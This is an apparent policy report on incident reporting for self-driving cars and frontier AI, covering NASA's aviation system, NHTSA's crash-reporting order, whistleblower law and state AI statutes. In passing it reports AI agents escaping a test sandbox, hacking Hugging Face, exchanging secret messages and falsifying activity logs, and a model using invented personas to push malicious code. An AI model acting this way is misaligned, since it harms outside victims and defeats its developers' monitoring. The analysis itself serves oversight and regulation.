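A later email suggests that the new procedure did not satisfy everyone. About five years into the project, another manager in the unit sent Uber's chief executive a 1,500-word email, which Efrati, a reporter at The Information, obtained. The manager wrote that "something has to be said before a disaster befalls us". Writing to the chief executive suggests that the manager did not trust the normal channels, but much of the complaint concerned the car's slow technical progress, so the email is weak evidence about the safety department.

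### What NASA's reporting system protects

Uber encouraged its operators to report their own violations, but it also threatened to dismiss anyone who used a phone at the wheel. Few people will report themselves if they could be fired for it. American aviation had the same problem in the 1970s.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting programme, but pilots were reluctant to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had expertise in aviation and no power to punish anyone, took over collecting the reports.

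Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can all send reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. Analysts read each report and may call the reporter for details. They then remove identifying information and send the reporter the strip of the form with their name on it as proof of filing. NASA warns the FAA and others about urgent hazards and puts anonymised reports in a public database.

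FAA rules protect the reporter by forbidding the agency from using the report itself in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also waives the penalty for a violation if the person filed a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.

Both protections have limits. The FAA can still investigate using other evidence, and a finding of violation can stay on a pilot's record even without a penalty. The waiver does not cover accidents, crimes or a lack of qualification, and NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the names attached. The programme also does not stop an airline from disciplining its own staff. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports does not measure how often something happens.

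The arrangement works best for near misses, which are also the events a company can most easily lose track of. AI has no close equivalent, and whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report their employer's wrongdoing rather than their own mistakes. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI staff traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the run could continue. Someone in that position who has second thoughts a day later needs to be able to admit a mistake safely. Developers can offer this protection themselves by promising not to discipline anyone who promptly reports an honest error, with exceptions for concealment and recklessness.

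### Reporting channels at AI developers

Until recently, some AI developers' contracts discouraged employees from speaking at all. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They added that ordinary whistleblower laws were little help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

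Some developers have since published internal policies. In 2024, OpenAI published one on raising concerns. Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a policy for reporting suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its commitments on catastrophic risk. In *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), AIWI welcomed the chance to read the policy but did not consider it complete. The policy's scope limits its use for near misses, because a misconfigured test that lets a model onto the internet may be dangerous without breaching any of the company's commitments.

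California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has set a legal minimum for protecting employees who report risks since the start of 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) forbids them to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the law's transparency rules or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the report is true, and may make it to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

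Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide a channel for anonymous reports. They have to update the reporter every month on the investigation and any action taken, so the channel must let them reply without revealing who the reporter is. Every quarter they must share the reports and responses with officers and directors, except anyone accused in the report. If an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the developer has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

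Shifting the burden of proof matters because motives are hard to establish from outside. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. SB 53 might not have helped her much, because her concerns probably fell outside its definition of a catastrophic risk. The definition covers only risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

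*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, identifies several weak points in the anonymous channel. Nothing explicitly bars a company from trying to work out who sent a report. The company's own lawyers may run the channel, although their duty is to the company. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel but must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation, so someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could be identified and have no protection. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliation, a trivial sum for a company of this size, though LawAI notes that the employee could also sue for damages. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts that the law's vague remedies will make such suits long and expensive.

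### The dispute over who is covered

Early drafts of SB 53 protected all employees, contractors, board members and corporate officers. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 narrowed the main protection to employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A California Assembly committee listed the removal of contractors among the late changes and warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions.

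The San Francisco Public Press, a nonprofit newsroom, reported that several early supporters regretted the result. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, called the narrower scope "concerning", and Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy objected that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know whether a danger met the threshold. The Public Press also found that federal laws for aviation, railways and the motor industry protect contractors and cover a wider range of hazards.

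Sunny Gandhi of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He argued that if too many people have protection, more of them will use it unfairly, and that developers have a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, stressed that it protects reports about dangerous but legal practices. He did not explain the late amendments, saying he could not recall the details.

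Some of the criticism goes too far, because the amendments left ordinary employees with more protection than the headlines suggested. SB 53 covers reports of a foreseeable risk, although the Public Press lists it as offering no protection before harm occurs. An employee needs reasonable cause, not proof. LawAI points out that California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53, including a misleading public statement or a failure to report an incident.

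The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend. Developers hire outsiders to attack and evaluate their models, and they may be the first to see a dangerous result. Irregular, one such outsider, built several of the tests that went wrong in 2026, and a contractor photographed the trail of blood at Cruise. Gandhi's worry about trade secrets is a reason to control where a report goes, since a confidential report to a regulator need not reveal anything to competitors. It does not explain why a contractor should have less protection than an employee who knows the same secret.

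The threshold of 50 casualties is also too high for near misses, because a junior engineer who sees an agent using a forbidden message board cannot tell how many people it might eventually hurt. LawAI contrasts this threshold with New York's existing law, which covers significant harm to even one person.

### Which near misses to log, and who must answer

SB 53 leaves developers free to do better in their own procedures. A frontier developer should log a near miss whenever a model could have harmed an outsider, or whenever a safeguard failed in a way that might have let it. The incidents of 2026 suggest at least these categories:

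- A model reaches a network, account or computer outside the area assigned to it, even if it does nothing there.
- A model tries to obtain passwords or permissions that nobody gave it, whether or not it succeeds.
- A model hides or misdescribes its actions, or communicates with other agents through a channel that its developers did not provide.
- Staff discover that a sandbox, monitor or other safeguard was missing, misconfigured or switched off without approval.
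- Staff investigate a serious alert and let the run continue. The log should include their reasons.

Each entry should separate what the model did from the model's own explanation, which Anthropic found to be unreliable. The developer should also record how many runs it conducted and how many it checked. Without those totals, it won't be able to interpret its count of incidents, just as Uber couldn't interpret its 18 phone violations.

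A single log would have helped OpenAI. If one person had read the warnings from May, June and early July together, the company might well have kept the tests shut down.

That person should be a named safety officer who works outside the team running the tests and can stop a run without asking that team's managers. The officer should answer every report in writing, whether it comes from an employee or a contractor. If the problem could still be happening, the officer should first reply within a day and say whether testing will continue. SB 53's monthly updates are far too slow for this. Miller wrote five days before the Tempe crash, and OpenAI's June alert came two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. If the officer misses the deadline, the report should go automatically to the chief executive. Anyone who disagrees with the answer to their report should be able to take it to a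 board member.

The main practical objection is volume. Anthropic's August search covered hundreds of millions of transcripts, and no safety officer can read more than a tiny fraction of them. Software will have to do most of the sorting, and it will miss some cases. Staff would also learn to ignore a log full of trivial entries, much as Uber's operators stopped watching a car that rarely failed. The one-day deadline should therefore apply to every report a person chooses to write and to the most serious automatic alerts, and the officer should check a random sample of the rest.

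## How the US crash-reporting order works

Before the Tempe crash, Uber decided what went into its crash records, and NHTSA had no dependable way to check them. NHTSA's early-warning rules required some manufacturers to report deaths and injuries, but only once a quarter and only if someone had alleged a defect. Companies that operated automated cars but didn't manufacture them were mostly exempt, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*.

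The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) issued the Standing General Order in June 2021. It covers cars with an automated driving system (ADS) and cars with Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human has to keep watching the road.

### Legal basis and the companies named

The federal vehicle safety law lets NHTSA "require, by general or special order, any person to file reports", so the agency did not have to write a regulation first, which usually takes years. It served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The list attached to NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) includes carmakers, chip suppliers, bus operators and small start-ups. One recipient was Robbie Miller, who had warned Uber's executives in 2018 and by then ran the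 self-driving company Pronto AI.

The current list has 106 companies. A company not on it doesn't have to report unless NHTSA serves it with the order, and private owners never have to report. A listed company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

### What makes a crash reportable

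The order applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash to the end of the crash. The crash must also have an outcome on NHTSA's list. The serious outcomes are a death, a trip to a hospital for treatment, a deployed air bag, a towed vehicle and harm to a "vulnerable road user", such as a pedestrian or cyclist. The details have changed between versions of the order.

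The 30-second window allows for the handover between software and driver. Without it, a company would not have to report a crash if its system switched off just before impact. Since 2023 the order has also covered failed attempts to switch the system on.

A reportable crash must involve a physical impact, but the automated car need not be part of it. If a robotaxi brakes abruptly and two cars behind it collide, the robotaxi counts as involved as soon as someone alleges that its braking contributed to the collision.

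Whether a company must report a crash does not depend on who was at fault. NHTSA explained in *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) that it had made the definition of a crash "both broad and objective" to limit companies' judgement calls. The San Francisco crash supports this approach. A human driver hit the pedestrian first and then fled, so a rule based on fault would have given Cruise a reason to stay silent while it worked out who was to blame. A company may also misunderstand events at first, as Cruise's press team did.

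William Marsh, chief executive of Robo Shepherd, objects to the order's definition of "crash." In *Proposal to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2026), he argues that the term is loaded and covers many events manufacturers cannot influence. His objection is fair when it comes to how the totals look in a headline. But if companies could leave those events out, they would first have to judge their own influence on each one, and NHTSA kept the definition.

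The reporting clock starts when a company has "notice", which means information from any source and in any form, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit, even if the company has not verified the information or disagrees with it. First reports are therefore incomplete and contain mistakes, but NHTSA prefers that to waiting, because evidence disappears. The definition leaves a large gap, because NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires a company to pass on new information it receives but not to look for any.

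Most of the form consists of short factual fields covering the car's identity and odometer reading, who was responsible for driving, which system was on, how the company first heard of the crash, what the car hit and the worst injury alleged. A free-text narrative describes what happened before, during and after the crash. The narrative is the only place for a fact such as the dragging in San Francisco, which Cruise left out of its report.

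### Three versions of the triggers and clocks

NHTSA has amended the order three times. The *First Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021) came within weeks and did not substantively change what companies had to report. By December 2021, NHTSA (2021) had decided to relax the deadline for air bag and tow-away crashes, and it did so in its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023). The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, made larger changes.

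| | 2021 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Death or hospital treatment** | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days |
| **Vulnerable road user** | Involved in any way: 1 day, with an update on day 10 | Involved in any way: 1 day, with an update on day 10 | Struck by a vehicle: 5 days |
| **Air bag deployed** | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days |
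| **Vehicle towed** | 1 day, with an update on day 10 | 5 days | 5 days, for ADS cars only |
| **Other ADS crashes** | All, by the 15th of the next month | All, by the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month if damage exceeds $1,000, or if the ADS car was alone or struck something |
| **Later news about a crash** | By the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month, for five-day reports and listed fields only |
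| **Nothing to report** | Monthly confirmation | Monthly confirmation | No report |
| **Several companies responsible** | Each reports | Each reports | One reports, unless another has materially different information |

Three hypothetical crashes show what the third amendment changed. Suppose they all happen on Monday 1 June 2026 and the companies learn of them that day.

Suppose another car throws a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi, which hits her, and an ambulance takes her to hospital. Under the 2023 rules, the robotaxi company has to report the crash by 2 June and send an update on 11 June. Under the 2025 rules, it has until 6 June to report. If the company learns on 7 June that the car also dragged her, it would have to include that in the 11 June update under the 2023 rules, but would have until 15 July under the 2025 rules. The company is supposed to tell NHTSA about an error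 in its report as soon as possible, but it could argue that a newly discovered fact is not an error.

In the second example, a robotaxi brakes hard for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. The car behind runs into it and causes $2,000 of damage, but nobody is hurt. Under the 2023 rules the pedestrian is "involved" because she influenced the driving, so the company has to report the crash the next day. Under the 2025 rules she is involved only if a vehicle strikes her, so the crash goes into the monthly reports, due on 15 July. If the damage were only $800, the company would not have to report the crash, because the robotaxi was not the only vehicle in it and did not strike the other car.

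In the third case, a driver using Level 2 assistance hits a barrier. The car has to be towed, but no air bag deploys and nobody goes to the hospital. The 2023 rules required the manufacturer to report a crash like this within five days, but the current rules don't require a report.

Of the crashes that the $1,000 threshold leaves out, minor rear-end collisions matter most for finding software faults. Rear-end collisions made up most of Uber's list of crashes before Tempe. The other driver is often at fault, but a cluster of these crashes can also mean that the automated cars brake when they shouldn't. NHTSA, which has read thousands of reports and knows them better than its critics do, argues that minor collisions seldom gave it anything to act on. But the threshold selects crashes by repair cost, which reveals little about how the software behaved.

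### Burden, loosening and the order's status in 2026

Carmakers objected to the one-day deadline from the start. In its *Auto Innovators Comment to PRA Notice on SGO* (2021), the Alliance for Automotive Innovation proposed five days instead. The alliance's members make about 99 percent of the cars and light trucks sold in the United States.

NHTSA eventually agreed. One-day reporting forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often took several days to begin its own follow-up. NHTSA said most companies contacted it immediately about particularly noteworthy crashes anyway. It also found that duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. In 2026 the alliance asked for five business days instead of five calendar days, and NHTSA refused.

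The paperwork itself is a small expense for companies that put automated cars on public roads. NHTSA estimates that it takes two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year for the whole industry, down from 31,319 under the previous version of the order. It puts the labour cost at about $2.4 million a year, or roughly $22,000 per company. Some commenters disputed the estimates, and the two-hour figure does not include the cost of having an engineer and a lawyer on call every weekend.

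Safety advocates want the order to stay strong. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports argued that oversight based on mandatory reporting "remains essential". Other commenters asked NHTSA to add near misses, mileage or independent verification. Aleksandar Bauranov, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, would add sensor failures, emergency braking and cases where a remote human operator takes over. He notes that Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses more than 20 times in the last school year. The order does not cover such violations when no crash occurs.

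NHTSA rejected all these additions, mostly because of the extra burden. It also pointed out that verification would delay the reports. It can still ask for mileage and other details when it investigates a company. It also learns of some incidents from complaints and the press.

The industry was right about duplicates and probably about the deadline for crashes that only damage cars. Its argument for giving companies five days to report a death is weaker because it relies on their habit of contacting NHTSA voluntarily. A company that wants to hide something is the least likely to do that, and the agency issued the order partly because voluntary and other early notice had been patchy. Slow follow-up is a real problem, but it could equally justify hiring more investigators, and Bauranov reports that NHTSA lost a quarter of its staff in 2025.

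The order is due to run until April 2028. NHTSA also needs approval from the White House budget office to collect the reports, under a law meant to limit federal paperwork. The office last approved the collection on 6 March 2023, for three years. In May 2026, after receiving 14 comments, NHTSA announced that it would keep the order as it was and asked the office to approve the collection for another three years. It called this a "reinstatement", which suggests that the old approval had lapsed. Under the paperwork law, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks a valid approval number, so a lapse could give a company an excuse not to report.

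NHTSA is also planning a regulation that would make the order permanent. It had not published a proposal by May 2026.

### What the data can and cannot show

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. They are poorly suited to ranking companies, though newspapers and researchers want to use them that way. Companies do not report how many cars they run or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. The only mileage the form asks for is the odometer reading of the car that crashed. NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and says it did not design the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons.

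Companies also vary widely in their ability to detect crashes. A robotaxi company monitors its fleet through cameras and live data links and usually learns of a crash immediately. A manufacturer of privately owned cars may not learn of one unless the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that driver assistance was on. A manufacturer whose cars send back detailed crash data can therefore report more crashes, and look less safe, than one that receives less data.

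NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports a year on ADS cars and 3,704 on Level 2 cars, although manufacturers have installed Level 2 systems on millions of vehicles. These totals don't show that robotaxis are far more dangerous, because robotaxis drive on busy streets for much of the day with the system on, their operators miss very few crashes, and the order covers more of their crashes than of Level 2 cars' crashes.

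The reports also contain errors. Some companies labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or ADS as Level 2, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this. Duplicate reports can inflate the counts when the agency cannot match them to the same crash.

Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold three items as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the car was operating within the conditions its designers intended, and the narrative. In the narrative, they must bracket the specific words they want withheld. NHTSA still sees everything, but the public does not, and NHTSA says it cannot share the withheld text with state governments either. A properly filed request keeps the text secret until the agency's chief counsel rules on it. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the data, warns that a redaction does not mean the agency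 has accepted the company's claim of confidentiality.

### Tesla's redactions and Waymo's published figures

Tesla uses this option heavily. Its incident summaries in NHTSA's database are redacted, according to Bauranov. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for withheld crash data, Tesla argued in a 2025 court filing that releasing the data would help its competitors and harm it financially. The argument is reasonable for software version numbers, since a rival could match them to crashes and learn which release had problems. It is much weaker for a description of what a car did on a public street, where any bystander could have filmed it.

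Tesla has also filed crash reports late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had submitted many reports several months or more after the crashes, although most were due within one or five days of the company learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it told the agency it had fixed.

The reporting deadline runs from when a company has notice of a crash, so a report filed long after the crash does not automatically break the order. But notice includes electronic information from inside the company. If a car had already sent Tesla the crash data, Tesla would struggle to argue that it had no notice just because nobody had read the data.

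Waymo publishes its crash counts and its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate crash rates and is missing from the data collected under the order. It also compares these figures with estimates for human drivers. By the company's own analyses, its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Bauranov suggests that Waymo publishes this information because it recognises that a lack of public trust could limit its expansion.

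Waymo also reports favorable crash numbers, and it does the analysis itself. But the order provides a partial check, because Waymo must report many of the same crashes to NHTSA or face penalties, and outsiders can compare those reports with the company's own data.

Deaths are still too rare to show much about whether self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Waymo had logged 200 million miles and two deaths by February 2026, which Bauranov calls a somewhat better rate than that of human drivers. At the American average of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about 2.2 deaths over the same distance, and a difference of 0.2 could easily be chance.

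### Robotaxis that keep moving after contact

The reports are more useful for finding repeated behaviour than for ranking companies. Bauranov found cases in NHTSA's database of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets in the two years after the San Francisco crash. In one case, eight months after that crash, a Waymo car hit a metal barrier while turning and tried to pull over. The barrier had hooked onto the car, and the car pushed it along and scraped five parked vehicles before stopping.

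No one could have seen from a single company's records that Cruise's mistake was part of a wider pattern. But Bauranov doesn't say how many crashes fit the pattern, and moving after contact is sometimes right, such as when a car needs to clear a live traffic lane. Waymo provides more than 95 percent of American robotaxi rides, so the pattern may mostly reflect how Waymo's cars behave.

The finding also depends on the narratives, because the rest of the form records little about what a car did after the impact. Tesla redacts its narratives, so outsiders can't use them to check whether its robotaxis do the same thing.

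### Features that suit AI incidents

The order's trigger is the part most worth copying for AI incidents. A developer can usually tell from its logs that a model entered an outsider's computer. It is much harder to establish why, and Anthropic's first explanation of its 2026 incidents was wrong. Google decided that it did not have to disclose its models' break-ins, partly because they had done no harm. A rule triggered by the entry itself would have required Google to disclose them.

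Neither NHTSA's physical-contact requirement nor its 30-second window makes sense for software. Code that an agent uploads may do damage long after the run ends, so an AI rule should cover any harm traceable to the run.

Allegations from outsiders should count as notice, as they do for cars, because victims and independent researchers found some of the 2026 attacks first. It is harder to decide whether unread records should count. A transcript of Anthropic's January incident existed from the start, but nobody at the company noticed the incident until August. Counting unread transcripts as notice would have made Anthropic seven months late, but not counting them would let a developer delay its reports by not looking. The fairest solution is probably to start the reporting deadline at discovery and separately require regular searches, which NHTSA's order does not do.

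In 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to confirm each month that they had nothing to report. This requirement is worth reconsidering for AI developers, because it takes little time to meet and makes them answerable for saying they have nothing to report. The confirmation could also include the number of test runs and how many of them the developer searched for incidents, so that readers could judge the incident count.

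Duplicate reports would also be more useful for AI than for cars. Hugging Face knew that an agent had attacked it but not whose agent it was, while OpenAI had the missing information. An authority that received both accounts could have connected them sooner.

NHTSA listed in advance the few items that companies may ask to keep confidential and made the rest public by default. This approach would work for AI incidents if the regulator also had a deadline for ruling on each request, so that a company could not keep its account of an incident secret indefinitely just by asking. The protected item would be the method of attack, at least until the victims had fixed the flaw.

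## Deciding which AI incidents must be reported

NHTSA's crash-reporting order relies mostly on facts a company can check within hours, such as whether an air bag deployed or someone went to hospital. The laws that now apply to frontier developers set harder tests. In California, New York and Illinois, a developer has to report only a "critical safety incident". California officials concluded that the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 did not qualify as one.

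### What SB 53 requires

Under SB 53's definition, as Counsel Stack reproduces it, any one of four events is a critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), or changes or copies them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
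- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, which does not include a fall in a company's share price. The risk must also come from a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evading the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or committing what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

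Only the deception test can apply before anyone is harmed. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, amendments in the bill's final weeks narrowed it by adding "death or bodily injury" to the tests for weights and loss of control. As a result, if a thief copied the weights of a developer's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone was hurt.

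Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not have to identify the victims or the cause. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to. Members of the public can also send reports, as Hugging Face could have done, but Cal OES has to review only those from developers.

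When a critical safety incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police rather than Cal OES. This shorter deadline applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose an agent escapes from a test and starts interfering with a hospital's computers. The escape becomes a critical safety incident only once a patient is harmed, unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the definition requires. The 24-hour rule may therefore not apply when a warning would be most useful.

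Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page directs them and the incident reports to the same confidential portal.

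California's SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, in AGORA's online archive of AI laws). Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Because the ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk, a misleading account of a small break-in might not violate it.

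Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, though Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. These annual reports may be vague, because so few companies train frontier models that a detailed entry could reveal which one was involved.

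### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of SB 53. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, with New York adding an oversight office and Illinois adding independent audits. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that all three define a critical safety incident identically.

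New York's governor signed the final amendments to the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) adds that the RAISE Act exempts universities and covers only models developed or operated at least partly in New York. Illinois's governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

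The reporting period starts at a different point in each of the three states. In California, it starts when the developer discovers the incident. In New York, it starts when the developer has determined that a critical safety incident occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In Illinois, under the bill text in the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72 hours start once the developer learns enough to support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

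Illinois has the best of these rules because a company can put off a formal determination for weeks while its lawyers debate the word "deceptive", but it cannot so easily deny what its staff already knew. New York's 72-hour deadline could fall later than California's 15-day deadline if the company is slow to make that determination.

The European Union has two separate sets of incident-reporting duties. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. It requires the provider to report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 applies to a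 frontier model only when the model is part of a high-risk system.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets specific deadlines for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code and Meta refused, but Article 55 binds all four. Developers who follow the code must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

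| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois Safety Measures Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Critical safety incident | Same as California | Same as California | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | Serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk, including serious cybersecurity breaches |
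| **Clock** | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours from determination | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 15 days from awareness; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements | From awareness of the model's involvement: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
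| **Recipient** | Cal OES; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | Office in the Department of Financial Services | State emergency agency and Attorney General; for the 24-hour notice, any appropriate authority | National market surveillance authority | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records law | Probably similar to California | Exempt from public records law | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information | Same as Article 73 |
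| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $3 million per violation | Set by each country; for most provider duties, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | For breaching the Act: €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with many duties from 2028 | 2 August 2026 as adopted, though the EU has moved to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on | Duty since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

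The Illinois penalty comes from the Daily Herald, and the dates from Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Illinois will not produce its first annual summary of incidents until 2029.

### Testing the definitions on the Hugging Face break-in

On 10 August 2026, two California Assembly committees held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told them that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The hack falls short of SB 53's definition of an incident that must be reported.

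The test for stolen weights requires that the incident "results in death or bodily injury", and nobody was hurt, so the test isn't met. The test for loss of control isn't met for the same reason. OpenAI's agents had left their sandbox and were attacking another company. Most people would call that a loss of control, but the law counts it only if it causes injury or death.

The incident fails the catastrophic-risk test only because the harm was too small. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, which is one of the three listed kinds of conduct, but they did not harm 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage.

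The remaining test, deception, was easy to miss. The briefing for the hearing, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), described SB 53 as covering incidents that cause death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and did not mention deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* also omitted it, and said the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking.

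Arnold and Llerena examined the deception test in July. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but the public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They considered the final requirement, that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", the hardest to meet, because the break-in had caused limited financial harm and no injuries.

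The evidence of deception has since become stronger. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the break-in. According to Mission Local, it found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. Falsifying logs is a clear example of subverting a developer's monitoring. Snow's conclusion was reasonable on 10 August, but it is harder to defend now. The remaining doubt is about catastrophic risk, because the law does not specify how much of an increase is "material" or what would demonstrate it.

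During AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used invented people to promote its malicious code, which most people would consider deceptive. The deception test probably does not cover this incident either, because it requires deception "against the frontier developer" and the model was deceiving the maintainers of a public software project, not Anthropic. The other 2026 break-ins caused no known injuries, and Anthropic found no concealment in its own four cases. Under the definition that three states now share, developers could probably have kept all of these incidents from the state, except possibly OpenAI's.

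The EU code comes closer to covering the Hugging Face break-in because it includes serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the breach was serious and whether the EU rules applied to an internal test involving an unreleased model. If so, it would have had five days to report the breach, from 20 July, when it learned its models were involved, to 25 July.

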